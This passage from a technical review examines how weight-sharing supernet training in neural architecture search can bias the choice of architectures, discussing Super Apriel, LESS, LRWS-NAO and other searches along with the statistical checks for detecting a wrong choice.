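A preset can also be a poor choice because the search used an inaccurate estimate of its cost. Three of the seven presets were chosen with an earlier cost model, in which a sliding-window layer cost 0.16 times as much as a full-attention layer, compared with 0.48 times in the later model. The difference arose largely because the earlier measurements used a window half as long. A placement with 30 sliding-window, 5 Kimi Delta and 13 Gated DeltaNet layers has a cost of 6.5 under the earlier model and 17.3 under the later one.

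These figures imply speedups of 7.4 and 2.8 times. In practice, the two presets with this mix were about 2.5 times as fast as full attention when writing 16,000 tokens. The search had therefore wrongly compared them with placements that were much faster in practice.

A placement's speed also depends on the hardware and the serving software. Ostapenko and colleagues point out that if a change in these shifts the frontier, uniformly trained placements remain usable, while the targeted ones may no longer be the best. They hedged against this by including presets from both cost models. This protects against a wrong estimate of speed, but not against a wrong early ranking of quality, because the program used the same supernet to select all the presets before fine-tuning.

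### Held-out tasks are not held-out placements

Ostapenko and colleagues evaluated the released model on several benchmarks that played no part in its development, which they call the unseen benchmarks. These include graduate-level science questions, programming problems and conversations that require tools. The benchmarks test whether the presets' abilities extend beyond the tasks that guided the search.

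The results for the released model do not test the choice of presets, because every placement they include is one of the eight that received targeted training. During fine-tuning, one of the 6× presets rose from 44.4% to 55.9% on the programming problems and from 12.3% to 34.2% on the conversations. Another placement might have improved as much or more with the same training.

One of the unseen benchmarks is also less independent than its name suggests. It reuses the 2025 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which had guided the search, but with a different prompt and stricter rules for extracting the answer. The change in format still revealed a weakness:

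| Preset | Lenient extraction (%) | Strict extraction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention throughout | 86.7 | 82.7 |
| 2.9× | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| 6.9× | 73.3 | 26.7 |
| 10.7× | 66.7 | 24.4 |

The fastest presets produced many of the right answers, but often not in the required form. Held-out evaluations can therefore show that development scores overstate a preset's usefulness, but they would show this for a correctly chosen preset as well as for a false optimum.

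### The missing comparison

Ostapenko and colleagues list a controlled comparison of targeted and uniform training at full scale as a priority for future work. Nobody appears to have published one for the 15-billion-parameter model.

The comparison would take considerable but not prohibitive compute. At the reported speed, training on 60 billion tokens takes about 82 hours on 120 H100 graphics processors, so a uniform control of the same length would take roughly another 82 hours. Searching the control for a new frontier would add a few thousand evaluations of a few seconds each. Training the new winners as much as the presets would take the most compute.

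Outside researchers could also run the comparison, because ServiceNow released *SuperApriel-15b-Base*, a checkpoint from before the targeted stage, and offers it for research on placements. They could use their own fine-tuning data, as long as both runs used the same data. The result would apply to that data, but it would still show whether targeting can change the winner at this size.

### Jet-Nemotron and Apriel-H1

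Other teams have converted full-attention language models into mixed ones without this feedback between scores and training. Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jet-Nemotron*, describe an NVIDIA search that completes its uniform training before it compares placements. For the two-billion-parameter version, they started from a public model with 28 layers and added a cheaper form of attention to each. The search then worked as follows:

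1. Train random combinations of the two options for 50 billion tokens, with most of the original network frozen.
2. Use beam search, which extends several promising partial choices at a time, to decide which layers should keep full attention.
3. Fix this placement and compare designs for the cheaper layers.
4. Train the one resulting model for another 400 billion tokens.

The model kept full attention in layers 15 and 20, which mattered most for retrieving information from a text. It used sliding windows in layers 21 and 22, which mattered most for multiple-choice questions. The problem is much smaller than Super Apriel's because there are only 378 ways to choose two layers out of 28.

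Gu and colleagues found that learning where to place the full-attention layers worked better than spacing them evenly, raising accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 52.8% to 55.8%. This is good evidence against even spacing, but it doesn't show that the chosen layers would still be the best after the long final training, which no other placement received. The final model also uses a different low-compute mechanism from the one in the search, although Gu and colleagues report that the important layers stayed the same when they tried other mechanisms.

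Testing a second placement would have taken far more compute than finding the first. The supernet stage for choosing layers took 808 GPU hours, and the final training took 8,160. Selective training during the search could not have produced a false optimum, but an ordinary reversal in the ranking late in training could have gone unnoticed.

*Apriel–H1* (2025), an earlier project from ServiceNow, starts with a 50-layer full-attention model and gradually replaces the attention in some layers with Mamba, a mechanism that needs less compute and also keeps a summary of fixed size. To choose the first 25 layers to convert, the team bypassed each layer in turn, without any training, and measured how much accuracy fell on MMLU. They converted the layers whose removal reduced accuracy the least.

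For later conversions, they tested each remaining attention layer in the same way. They replaced attention with Mamba in that layer alone, trained the model for 100 steps and recorded the final distillation loss. In each round, they then converted the layers with the lowest losses and trained the model for longer. The number of converted layers rose from 25 to 27, 30, 34, 37 and finally 40.

In the trials, the ranking of the layers changed within the 100 steps, as some layers that began with a higher loss than others ended with a lower one. *Apriel–H1* therefore compares layers by their loss after training, not before. But 100 steps may still be too few for a layer that adapts slowly, and a trial of one layer at a time can't show how several conversions will work together.

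The trials are equally long, so no layer wins because it had more training than the others. But each choice is permanent. Once a layer has switched to Mamba, later trials cover only the remaining attention layers, so they never test whether converting a different layer would have been better. By then the converted layers have also had much more training with Mamba, so comparing them directly with a newly converted layer would favour them. A fair test would return to the model as it was before the first conversion, convert a different set of 25 layers and train the model for just as long.

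*Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also ranks layers by importance scores obtained from a small amount of training. The reliability of such rankings depends on whether they would hold after the much longer training that follows. Super Apriel's stability measurements address this question for uniform distillation.

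## LESS and LRWS-NAO: two 2026 searches whose scoring model keeps changing

Ostapenko and colleagues could check how stable their rankings were because they scored the same placements at every checkpoint. This check is harder in LRWS-NAO and LESS, two architecture searches from late 2026 that train their supernets further and add new candidates between rounds of scoring. When the best score rises from one round to the next, the search may have found a better candidate, or the new weights may give higher scores.

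Suppose the best score in one round is M₁. In the next round, the same candidates reach a best score of M₂ with the new weights, and the best score among all candidates, old and new, is N₂. The rise is then

N₂ − M₁ = (N₂ − M₂) + (M₂ − M₁).

The first bracket is the new candidates' lead over the old ones when the same weights score both. The second comes entirely from the change in weights. A search can separate the two only if it scores the old candidates again. Even then, the first bracket is biased toward the new candidates if they received more of the recent training.

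### One round of LRWS-NAO

*Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (Dhanush M and Joseph, 2026) describes LRWS-NAO, which searches about 2.7 × 10³¹ descriptions of image classifiers. It tries to reduce sharing bias by giving each shared convolution a separate correction for each input source. Input source i uses the weights W + A_iB_i, where W is the shared weight matrix and the correction A_iB_i has rank at most 16, so it adds few parameters.

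The search starts with a pool of 2,000 random architectures. One round works as follows:

1. Train the supernet for 80 epochs. For each batch of images, the program picks an architecture at random from the current pool and updates only the weights it uses.
2. Score the current pool and all earlier architectures with the new weights.
3. Train a second network, the controller, on these scores. It learns to turn an architecture into a list of numbers, to predict the score from those numbers, and to turn such a list back into an architecture.
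4. Take the 100 architectures with the highest scores and shift their numbers towards a higher predicted score. From the second round, a learned policy suggests some of the shifts.
5. Turn the shifted numbers back into architectures. The valid new ones form the next pool.

The fourth round ends after step 2. The program then trains the top five architectures separately for 50 epochs each and fully trains the best one.

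Scores influence which architectures are trained next, because each new pool descends from 100 top-scoring architectures. In the published algorithm, an architecture gets no more direct training once its round is over, and can improve only through parts it shares with newer ones. Step 2 scores old and new architectures with the same weights, but those weights were most recently trained on the new pool. The original NAO method also trained its supernet on the current candidates, according to *Balanced One-shot Neural Architecture Optimization* (2019), which changed the sampling to balance architectures of different sizes.

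### The jump in the fourth round

| Round | Architectures scored | Supernet's highest training accuracy (%) | Mean score (%) | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 21.56 | 22.29 | 25.32 |
| 2 | 2,388 | 23.58 | 21.95 | 25.34 |
| 3 | 2,991 | 24.06 | 22.40 | 28.40 |
| 4 | 3,590 | 36.56 | 27.06 | 41.32 |

The best score stayed between 25% and 28% for three rounds and then reached 41.32%. Dhanush M and Joseph warn against crediting the increase to better architectures alone, because "the evaluator also changes".

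These figures confirm that the new weights contributed to the higher mean, though the paper does not make this calculation. Even if all 599 new architectures in the fourth round had scored 41.32%, the highest score of any, the 2,991 older ones would have needed a mean of 24.2% to bring the overall mean to 27.06%. Their mean had been 22.40% a round earlier, so the new weights raised it by at least 1.8 points, and probably by much more.

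It is still unclear how much of the rise in the best score came from the weights. The program rescored the older architectures in the fourth round, and the best of those scores would answer the question, but the published figures cover only the combined pool.

Higher scores also don't necessarily mean a better ranking. *How Does Supernet Help in Neural Architecture Search?* (2020) reports that on NAS-Bench-101, longer training raised the average supernet score above that of separately trained networks, but agreement with the true ranking sometimes fell.

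### What the predictor's 91% agreement measures

In the first three rounds, the controller ranked about 73%, 85% and 91% of the architecture pairs in a validation set in the same order as the supernet. These figures measure how well the controller imitates the supernet. Like Super Apriel's predictor, the controller learned from supernet scores, so it copies the supernet's errors. It also proposes more of the architectures that the supernet overrates.

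For example, suppose the supernet puts 60% of pairs in the right order. A controller that disagrees with it on 9% of pairs could be right on anywhere from 51% to 69%. Dhanush M and Joseph make a similar point about predicted gains. If every prediction is within ε of the stand-alone accuracy, a new architecture is certain to be better only if its predicted gain exceeds 2ε, and they do not know ε for their controller. The learned policy depends on the same predictions, because its reward is the predicted gain, not a measured one.

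### Separate training changed the order

The five finalists had almost identical supernet scores, and separate training reordered them:

| Supernet score (%) | Accuracy after 50 separate epochs (%) |
|---|---|
| 41.32 | 91.60 |
| 41.28 | 91.70 |
| 41.28 | 91.34 |
| 41.26 | 91.68 |
| 41.22 | 90.98 |

The supernet's top-ranked architecture came third, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings, adjusted for the tie, was 0.32. Some reordering was likely, since only 0.1 points separated the five scores and each architecture had one training run. The supernet's scores could not distinguish between its top architectures, but this comparison does not show whether a lower-ranked one was better. Training ten lower-ranked architectures as well, at about 24 minutes per 50-epoch run, would have added four hours to a search of about 35 hours.

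The second experiment was on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image, in this case street photographs. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, such as "car", the area where the prediction and the truth overlap is divided by the total area they cover, and the results are averaged over the classes. The search compared 128 cells, made up of a published reference cell and variants that differ from it in one or two of ten connections. Halfway through supernet training, the program began drawing half of its random picks from a policy that favoured high-scoring cells.

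Every tenth batch also trained only the reference cell. During the first half of training, this gave it about 15 times as many direct updates as any other cell, yet three variants outscored it in the finished supernet. The variants probably benefited almost as much from the reference cell's training, because they share at least eight of its ten connections.

Dhanush M and Joseph trained the reference and four variants separately, dropped two variants after 50,000 updates and continued with the other three cells:

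| Cell | Supernet mIoU (%) | After 50,000 updates (%) | After 150,000 updates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 44.52 | 60.60 | 66.00 |
| Variant 1 | 44.76 | 61.48 | 64.96 |
| Variant 2 | 44.70 | 59.85 | – |
| Variant 3 | 44.65 | 58.23 | – |
| Variant 4 | 44.48 | 60.75 | 66.61 |

Variant 1 led in the supernet and after 50,000 separate updates, but came last of the remaining three after 150,000. Variant 4 rose from last to first. In the second and third columns of scores, the cells shared no weights and had equal training, so the later reversal could have happened because they learned at different speeds, although each cell had only one run. If the search had given all the training after the first check to variant 1, that variant would have improved by 3.5 points and the search would have missed two better cells.

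The variants dropped at 50,000 updates might also have recovered, but variant 2 would have needed to gain 6.8 points to match the winner, and none of the others gained more than 5.9.

The final test of variant 4 against the reference was fair because both trained from scratch for 500,000 updates with the same settings. At their best checkpoints, variant 4 scored 74.3% and the reference 73.9%. On each network's 100 worst images, variant 4 scored 55.0% and the reference 55.4%. Dhanush M and Joseph had planned to confirm the choice with a second random seed but did not, so variant 4's 0.4-point lead could be luck.

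### How LESS compares candidates

LESS avoids comparing scores from different rounds. Gandhi and colleagues first train a supernet for 25 epochs with balanced sampling. On NAS-Bench-201, the search then runs for 60 rounds:

1. Propose 12 cells and add the incumbent, which is the winner of the previous round. The proposals come from a probability distribution that gradually shifts towards cells with good scores.
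2. Give each of the 13 cells its own copy of the current weights, and update each copy six times. Every update averages the gradients of the candidate and four companion cells, which together use each operation once on every connection. This adapts FairNAS's strict fairness.
3. Score all 13 on the same 1,024 validation images.
4. Start the next round from the winner's updated weights and discard the other copies.

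LESS awards points to cells by their rank in each round and returns the cell with the highest total over all the rounds, a method known as Borda scoring. In a round with 13 different cells, first place earns 1 point, second 11/12, third 10/12 and so on down to 0.

An experiment in *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* shows why each candidate needs its own copy of the weights. The paper scored 64 small cells after every batch near the end of supernet training. The cell that had just been trained usually ranked first, even if it was a poor one. When each cell continued training separately from the same saved weights, Kendall's tau with the true ranking rose to almost 0.8 within five batches. The six updates in LESS work on much the same principle.

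### Better at picking than at finding

To test the updates, Gandhi and colleagues ran LESS with and without them from 24 random seeds, starting both runs in each pair from the same supernet. After each search, they looked up the stand-alone validation accuracy of every cell it had tried.

| Average over 24 seeds | Without updates | With six updates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the returned cell (%) | 89.401 | 89.977 |
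| Accuracy of the best cell tried (%) | 90.676 | 90.730 |
| Selection regret (points) | 1.275 | 0.753 |
| Distinct cells tried | 147.0 | 124.9 |

The returned cell's accuracy improved by 0.577 points (95% confidence interval 0.262 to 0.891) and was better in 19 of the 24 pairs. The accuracy of the best cell tried improved by 0.054 points. Since the returned cell's accuracy equals that of the best cell tried minus the regret, about nine tenths of the gain came from choosing better among the cells tried.

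More search time alone did not achieve this. Across eight seeds, a version without updates ran for three times as many rounds as LESS and took 29% longer, but its average result was 0.64 points lower. However, the interval for that difference includes zero.

The benefit is also uncertain on other data. On CIFAR-100, the updates raised accuracy by 0.086 points, with an interval from −1.05 to 1.22, and regret hardly changed. On ImageNet16-120, a set of very small photographs in 120 classes, each of the eight searches tried a cell from the top 1% of the space, but the cells they returned were on average 2.7 points worse than the best they had tried.

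### Selection regret as a measurement

In the terms of optimisation theory, selection regret is inference regret minus simple regret. *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* (2026) distinguishes simple regret, the gap between the best possible result and the best point the search tried, from inference regret, the gap between the best possible result and the point the search recommends. (Mussi and colleagues use "simple regret" in another sense.) Simple regret requires noise-free values, as *BoLT* (2026) points out, and so does selection regret.

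Calculating regret from noisy values instead of true ones makes it look too large. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) examined 12 searches for prompts that would help a language model recognise toxic comments in six languages. On test data, the best prompt each search had tried beat the one it returned by an average of 0.021 in the worst language, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. But they had picked the best prompt using the same noisy data. When they picked it on one half of the data and measured its lead on the other, the average regret was −0.001.

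The same bias probably adds a little to the LESS figures, because the benchmark's accuracies also vary between training runs. It should have a smaller effect on the comparison between the two versions, since it inflates the regret of both.

A low regret can also simply mean that a search found little to choose from, as a search that tries one cell has no regret at all. In eight-seed tests of LESS, the versions that tried more cells had higher regret:

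| Version | Distinct cells | Best cell tried (%) | Returned cell (%) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | 133 | 90.66 | 90.04 | 0.62 |
| No correction against skip connections and empty links | 187 | 91.10 | 89.49 | 1.61 |
| No updates, 180 rounds | 217 | 90.76 | 89.40 | 1.36 |
| Uniformly random proposals | 705 | 91.39 | 89.01 | 2.38 |

Random proposals found the best cells but returned the worst. In the 24-seed test, the updates also reduced the number of cells tried, but the best cell among them was no worse, so a poorer pool does not fully explain the lower regret.

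### What could still favour early winners

In each round of LESS, all 13 cells start from the same weights and get six updates, but those weights already reflect the incumbent's earlier wins. After ten wins in a row, the incumbent has taken part in 60 retained updates and gets six more before the next scoring, while the newcomers get only six. The balanced groups do not prevent this, because only the incumbent's combination of operations appears in every retained update. Any advantage this gives the incumbent is inferred from the algorithm, as Gandhi and colleagues did not measure it.

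The scoring method could strengthen the advantage, because it adds up points instead of averaging them. Suppose cell X wins the first 35 rounds. In round 36 a better cell, Y, beats it and then wins every later round. X finishes with at least 35 points and Y with 25, so LESS returns X, even though Y won the only round in which they met. Early points may also be easier to win if the proposals improve during the search.

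In all 16 searches that Gandhi and colleagues checked for this, the returned cell had appeared in the most rounds. Eight of these searches used random proposals, which rarely suggest the same cell twice, so a cell appeared often mainly because it remained the incumbent. This may be one reason those eight searches picked so badly from such a good pool.

The searches in the larger DARTS space are more suspicious. In three of the six, one cell ranked first in all 60 rounds, against more than 500 others. If scoring were consistent and later proposals were as good as earlier ones, the best of that many cells would be among the first 13 only 2% to 3% of the time. Three such results suggest that the first winner had an advantage over later cells, although two of the three searches started from the same seed and returned the same cell. The proposals may also have got worse during the search.

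After retraining from scratch, cells that had won every round were not clearly more accurate than the others. On CIFAR-100, the same cell won every round in two of the three searches, and these two cells had the highest and lowest final accuracy (83.2% and 81.6%). On CIFAR-10, this happened in one of the three searches, and that cell ranked second in final accuracy.

Repeated high scores are not independent confirmation that a cell is good. Gandhi and colleagues examined 245 cells that had appeared in more than one round. Among cells that had reappeared by chance, averaging the scores raised the correlation with benchmark accuracy from 0.72 to 0.77. Among those that had been incumbents at some point, the correlation was close to zero with or without averaging. Former incumbents are probably similar in quality, which would lower the correlation in any case. But Gandhi and colleagues also warn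 that these cells' repeated scores are "selected by prior wins" and come from weights that those wins helped to shape.

### What the ablations test

In an ablation, Gandhi and colleagues replayed 16 completed searches with other ways of choosing the final cell. Adding up points over appearances gave an average accuracy of 89.85%, while taking the winner of the last round gave 89.96%. The difference is well within chance, so adding points did little harm on average. However, both rules used the same recorded scores, so the replay cannot show whether inherited weights or the incumbent's return had distorted those scores.

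No reported experiment removes the inheritance of weights. The version without updates comes closest, because its weights stay frozen after the initial training, but it also removes the six updates before each candidate is scored. Its lower accuracy could come from either change. The results for different numbers of updates suggest that accumulated training is not the main benefit. With one update per candidate instead of six, the winners pass on 60 updates over the whole search instead of 360, yet average accuracy over eight seeds was 90.13%, compared with 90.04% with six updates.

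Another control kept the inheritance but chose the balanced groups without regard to the candidate, to test whether a cell benefits from taking part in its own updates. LESS beat this control by an average of 1.01 points over eight seeds, but the median difference was only 0.06 and the 95% interval ran from −0.58 to 2.60. Most of the average difference came from two seeds in which the control's choice was very poor. Gandhi and colleagues treat the result as inconclusive.

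A researcher could isolate the effect of inheritance by giving every candidate six updates as before but starting each round from the original supernet weights. If new cells then replaced the incumbents more often, and the search returned cells that were at least as good, inheritance would be helping early winners keep their places. If the returned cells got worse, the inherited training would be helping the search find better cells.

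### Longer searches

Gandhi and colleagues also extended eight searches to 120 rounds. Average accuracy was 90.04% after 60 rounds, 90.20% after 90 and 90.18% after 120. Between rounds 60 and 120, the chosen candidate's accuracy rose in three searches, fell in one and stayed the same in four.

By then the searches were finding very few new cells. Each tried about 96 new cells in the first 30 rounds but only eight in the last 30, when the program had to draw almost 88,000 proposals to fill 360 places. Stable results at that stage are weak evidence that the choice was right, because each search was mostly comparing the leading cell with cells it had already beaten, using weights that the leader's own wins may have shaped.

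Re-scoring all the cells from the original supernet weights would be a better use of the time. A NAS-Bench-201 search tries about 125 distinct cells, and each evaluation takes about 0.4 seconds, so giving every cell six fresh updates and a new score would take less than a minute. This would remove any advantage from inherited weights, although the original supernet could still favour the wrong cells.

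## What each check can detect, and what it misses

Rescoring all the cells from the original supernet weights, which a LESS search could do in under a minute, removes one unfair advantage from a comparison. The other ways to check a search's choice differ mainly in whether they give the unchosen candidates the training they missed, and the ones that need the least compute do not.

### Checks without further training

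New test data removes luck from the winner's score but not the effect of unequal training, and a more accurate measurement can make a ranking worse. In *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures*, Ning, Tang and colleagues ranked architectures from the DARTS search space by their supernet scores on one to ten batches of 128 validation images, then compared the rankings with NAS-Bench-301, a benchmark that predicts stand-alone accuracy. After 1,000 epochs of supernet training, using more images improved the ranking. After 200 epochs it made the ranking worse, because the extra images often put architectures that had tied on one batch in the wrong order. With less noise in the scores, the ranking followed the undertrained supernet's errors more closely.

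A fixed random set of unselected candidates, like the canary placements of Ostapenko and colleagues, shows how the rest of the search space changes while the favourites train. After targeted training, these candidates usually score well below the favourites. This gap is expected whether or not the choice was right, so it does not confirm the choice.

Suppose a team believes there is a 60% chance that it chose correctly, and that the unselected candidates would fall behind 95% of the time whether or not the choice was correct. When they do fall behind, the chance that the team chose correctly is still 60%.

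The random set's low scores show that scores depend on training. If the favourites gain ten points while only they are being trained, and the random set gains one, the nine-point growth in their lead is only weak evidence that they are better configurations. Testing the choice requires comparing both sets after equal training.

The random set can sometimes refute a choice, because a candidate that beats a similarly efficient favourite despite much less training is probably better. Finding no such candidate is only weak evidence that the choice was right. If one candidate in a thousand is better than the winner, a random set of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one better candidate. If one in a million is better, the chance is 0.1%, even though Super Apriel's search space would then contain about 8 × 10²² better placements. Adding candidates that the search ranked just below the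 winner makes the set more likely to contain a serious rival.

### A parallel run with uniform training

A parallel run with uniform training, like the control in Super Apriel's small-model experiment, shows whether a winner's lead depends on targeted training. It can also show that targeting worked. On NAS-Bench-201, Ning and colleagues trained a supernet uniformly for 600 epochs, then trained only the highest-scoring tenth of the architectures until epoch 1,000. This raised Kendall's tau with the stand-alone ranking by 0.19 within that tenth.

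A uniform run can still rank the wrong candidate first, because candidates that share weights affect one another. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* describes four cells that shared one set of weights and took equal turns in training. The cell that did best after separate training scored worst of the four with the shared weights.

How well the supernet ranking matched the stand-alone ranking depended on which cells trained together. When one supernet contained all 64 cells in the search space, the rank correlation (tau) between the two rankings was 0.50. Splitting the cells at random into 16 small supernets lowered it to 0.17. Grouping similar cells into four supernets of 16 raised it to 0.71, but took four times as much training as a single supernet.

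### Equal short training of a shortlist

Training a few candidates separately for a short time removes both the unequal training and the shared weights. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues used this check at NVIDIA to design the Minitron models (*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, 2024). They made the models by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter language model (pruning) and retraining the rest to imitate the original.

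Scores taken immediately after pruning were misleading. The table gives the distillation loss (lower is better) for four ways of pruning the model to about eight or nine billion parameters.

| Parts removed | Loss before retraining | Loss after 1.8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons and attention heads | 5.07 | 0.42 |
| Neurons, heads, embedding channels and some layers | 5.35 | 0.38 |
| Neurons, heads and embedding channels | 6.33 | 0.37 |
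| Layers only | 8.35 | 0.49 |

Retraining swapped the versions ranked first and third by loss. After about 200 steps, the new leader's validation loss fell below that of the version with some layers removed.

To choose the final design, Muralidharan and colleagues listed every architecture that met their size limits, 15 with about eight billion parameters and 18 with about four billion. They retrained each for 400 steps, or 1.8 billion tokens. The ranking of the larger models changed considerably during the first 300 steps and then settled. Retraining all 15 larger models used 27 billion tokens, compared with 94 billion for the final model.

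The settled order is weaker evidence than it looks, because rankings change less when the weights hardly move. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, and if that schedule covered the 400 steps, the rate had dropped to about 15% of its starting value by step 300. Muralidharan and colleagues also trained only the chosen design for 94 billion tokens, so they could not have seen whether the order later reversed.

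### The runner-up, and full stand-alone training

The most direct test is to give the runner-up the same training as the winner, starting from weights saved before the targeted stage. In the earlier example, this would show that B was the better choice.

This test covers only one rival, so the choice of runner-up matters. In the search on street photographs, the cell that eventually won ranked last of five in the supernet but second after 50,000 updates of separate training. A team would do better to pick the runner-up after short, separate training runs than from the supernet's ranking.

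Full stand-alone training of every finalist is the strictest check, but its results are noisy. In the 64-cell experiment, the true ranking was based on each cell's average result over ten training runs from scratch. The cell that came first in a single round of training had an average true rank of 4.8, while the supernets' first choices ranked between 15.6 and 18.5. The top three from one round included a cell with an average true rank of 1.6, so repeating the training for a few close finalists is probably worth the compute.

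### Testing the cheap score on a random sample

A team can also test its proxy before the search relies on it, by fully training a random sample of candidates and comparing the two rankings. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rankitect*, did this at Meta for models that predict whether users will click on an item. They trained 60 random models from scratch on 28 billion examples each and compared the final order with two cheap scores:

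- Models that started from supernet weights and trained a little further reached a tau of about 0.6.
- Models trained from scratch and stopped after three billion examples reached about 0.8.

The supernet weights ranked the models better than early-stopped runs did only when each model trained on fewer than about 200 million examples. Wen and colleagues used early-stopped runs to score 5,000 models, then trained the best 100 further by successive halving until four remained. The test on 60 models used about 1.7 trillion examples, or 11% of the 15 trillion in the 5,000 short runs.

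In another search, Wen and colleagues trained a fixed baseline model alongside the supernet and scored each candidate relative to it. This corrects for day-to-day changes in the data, which would otherwise make scores from different times hard to compare, but not for differences in how much training the candidates have had.

The agreement between rankings from shared weights and rankings from separate pretraining can vary widely by task. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records*, searched 256 possible designs for models that make predictions from hospital records. For each of six tasks, they scored 150 designs with weights from a supernet and again after separate pretraining. Both versions had the same kind of fine-tuning for the task. Spearman's rho between the two rankings ranged from 0.41 for predicting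 readmission to 0.96 for recommending drugs.

All six tasks used the same pretrained supernet, so a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another. Model size may explain part of the high agreement on some tasks, since larger models generally did better on them.

This kind of test can take far more compute than the search itself. Based on the reported times, pretraining a design separately took about 29 minutes on one graphics processor, and fine-tuning it took about one minute. Testing 150 designs on a single task would therefore take about 75 hours, compared with one hour for a 30-candidate search that uses the supernet.

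Tau is less certain when fewer candidates are compared. Even if two rankings are unrelated, tau varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for 10 candidates, 0.13 for 30 and 0.09 for 60. In their competition entry, Liu and colleagues trained 30 networks separately on a twentieth of the data and compared their ranking with the supernet's after every epoch. They chose a late checkpoint with a high tau. Some of that high tau was probably luck, because they compared only 30 networks and chose from many checkpoints.

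### How a high correlation can hide a wrong choice

A short calculation shows how much disorder at the top Spearman's rho can hide. If a ranking of n candidates changes only by reversing the order of its top k, then

ρ = 1 − 2k(k² − 1) / (n(n² − 1)).

The table applies this to 1,000 candidates. Overlap is the share of the early top ten still in the top ten at the end.

| Group reversed | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Top-ten overlap | Final rank of the early winner |
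|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.999998 | 0.9998 | 100% | 10 |
| Top 100 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0% | 100 |
| Top 215 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0% | 215 |

An early winner can therefore finish 215th even when rho is 0.98. Complete reversals are unlikely in practice, but rho alone cannot rule them out.

Differences in how much compute candidates need to run can also inflate the correlation. Suppose 1,000 candidates fall into ten compute levels of 100 each, and every candidate at a higher level beats every candidate at a lower one. If the early scores get the levels right but order the candidates within each level at random, rho is still 0.99 on average and tau is about 0.90. Yet the search has to choose among candidates at the same level, where these scores are no better than chance.

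A search can also succeed when tau is low. Yu and colleagues point out that a supernet might order the top 10% of architectures perfectly and the rest at random. If the top 10% also rank above all the others, tau is only 0.19, although the search would choose the best architecture every time.

*To Share or Not To Share* (Pourchot, Ducarouge and Sigaud, 2020) found that the correlation also failed to predict how useful a supernet was. The paper compared supernet-guided search with random search in seven search spaces, each a part or version of NAS-Bench-101. Both methods had the same total time, including the supernet's training. The table gives results for five of these spaces. Its last two columns show how much further from the best architecture the guided search finished than random search did, so a negative number means the supernet helped.

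| Search space | Spearman's ρ | One finalist retrained (points) | Ten finalists retrained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four nodes feed the output | 0.64 | +0.68 | +0.07 |
| One node feeds the output | 0.68 | −1.37 | −0.24 |
| Whole benchmark | 0.56 | −0.88 | −0.24 |
| Cells with a direct link from input to output | 0.71 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Cells without that link | 0.46 | −0.54 | −0.55 |

With four nodes feeding the output, the search did worse than random search despite a correlation of 0.64. The supernet overrated cells with a 3-by-3 convolution in the first position. A few of these cells were among the best, but on average they were poor. Retraining ten finalists instead of one made up most of the shortfall.

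Random search with equal compute is therefore a useful baseline, because it exposes a score that gives no real guidance.

Two other measures are more relevant to a search: top-k overlap, used above for the top ten, and the regret from choosing the early leader. A team should report both at each compute level.

Top-ten overlap and regret each cover a weakness of the other. If the top ten finish in reverse order, the overlap is still 100%, but the regret shows how much the reversal matters. If the early leader finishes seventh but only 0.1 points behind the best candidate, the small regret shows that the mistake was minor. Both measures need final scores from equal training, because extra training for the chosen candidates inflates the early leader's score.

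### How noise lowers agreement among the leaders

It is also easy to mistake noise for instability. As with the Super Apriel canaries, some loss of agreement is expected in any group of top candidates with similar scores, an effect called range restriction.

Suppose the early and final scores are each a candidate's true quality plus independent noise, all following bell curves, and the true qualities never change. Let r be the correlation among all candidates, and let v be the variance of the final scores within the top group as a share of their variance overall. The correlation within the top group is then

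r√v / √(1 − r² + r²v).

For the top 5%, v is about 0.14. The table gives the resulting correlations.

| All candidates | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Agreement falls in every row, although the candidates' relative quality has not changed. The same calculation shows why Wen and colleagues were right to train their best 100 models further. A tau of 0.8 means the short runs order 90% of random pairs correctly, but among the top 2% of models they would order only about three quarters of pairs correctly.

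A team can measure the noise directly by scoring every candidate twice at the same checkpoint, on separate validation data, and calculating how well the two rankings agree within the top group. If the rankings from an early and a late checkpoint agree about as well as these two do, there is no sign that the ranking has changed.

The baseline for training noise is how well rankings agree when the same candidates are trained separately several times. In *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing*, ten rounds of separate training for 64 cells gave rankings that agreed at a tau of 0.71. Rankings from ten supernets had an average tau of 0.54 with one another when the starting weights differed, and 0.39 when only the order of training differed. The supernets were less consistent than separate training, but the gap is smaller when measured from 0.71 than from a perfect 1.

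Noise does not explain every case of poor agreement. Zhang and colleagues measured how well supernet rankings correlated with the true rankings within progressively smaller groups of the best architectures. On NAS-Bench-101, the correlation fell as the groups got smaller, as expected from range restriction. On NAS-Bench-201, the supernet had almost no advantage over random search within the best eighth of the space, but the correlation rose to 0.6 within the best 128th, or about 120 architectures.

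In the bell-curve model, narrowing the group can only lower the correlation, so the rise suggests a systematic error in the larger groups. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the smallest group no longer contained the operations that the supernet scored inaccurately, such as badly placed 3-by-3 convolutions.

### Stable rankings can be wrong

Checking rank stability across checkpoints takes little compute, and under uniform training it can show that a ranking is still changing. In the DARTS space, Ning and colleagues compared supernet checkpoints 100 epochs apart. Even after 1,000 epochs, only about 46% of the top 0.5% of architectures at one checkpoint were also in the top 0.5% at the next. The average accuracy had already levelled off by then, so tracking it would not have shown that the ranking was still changing.

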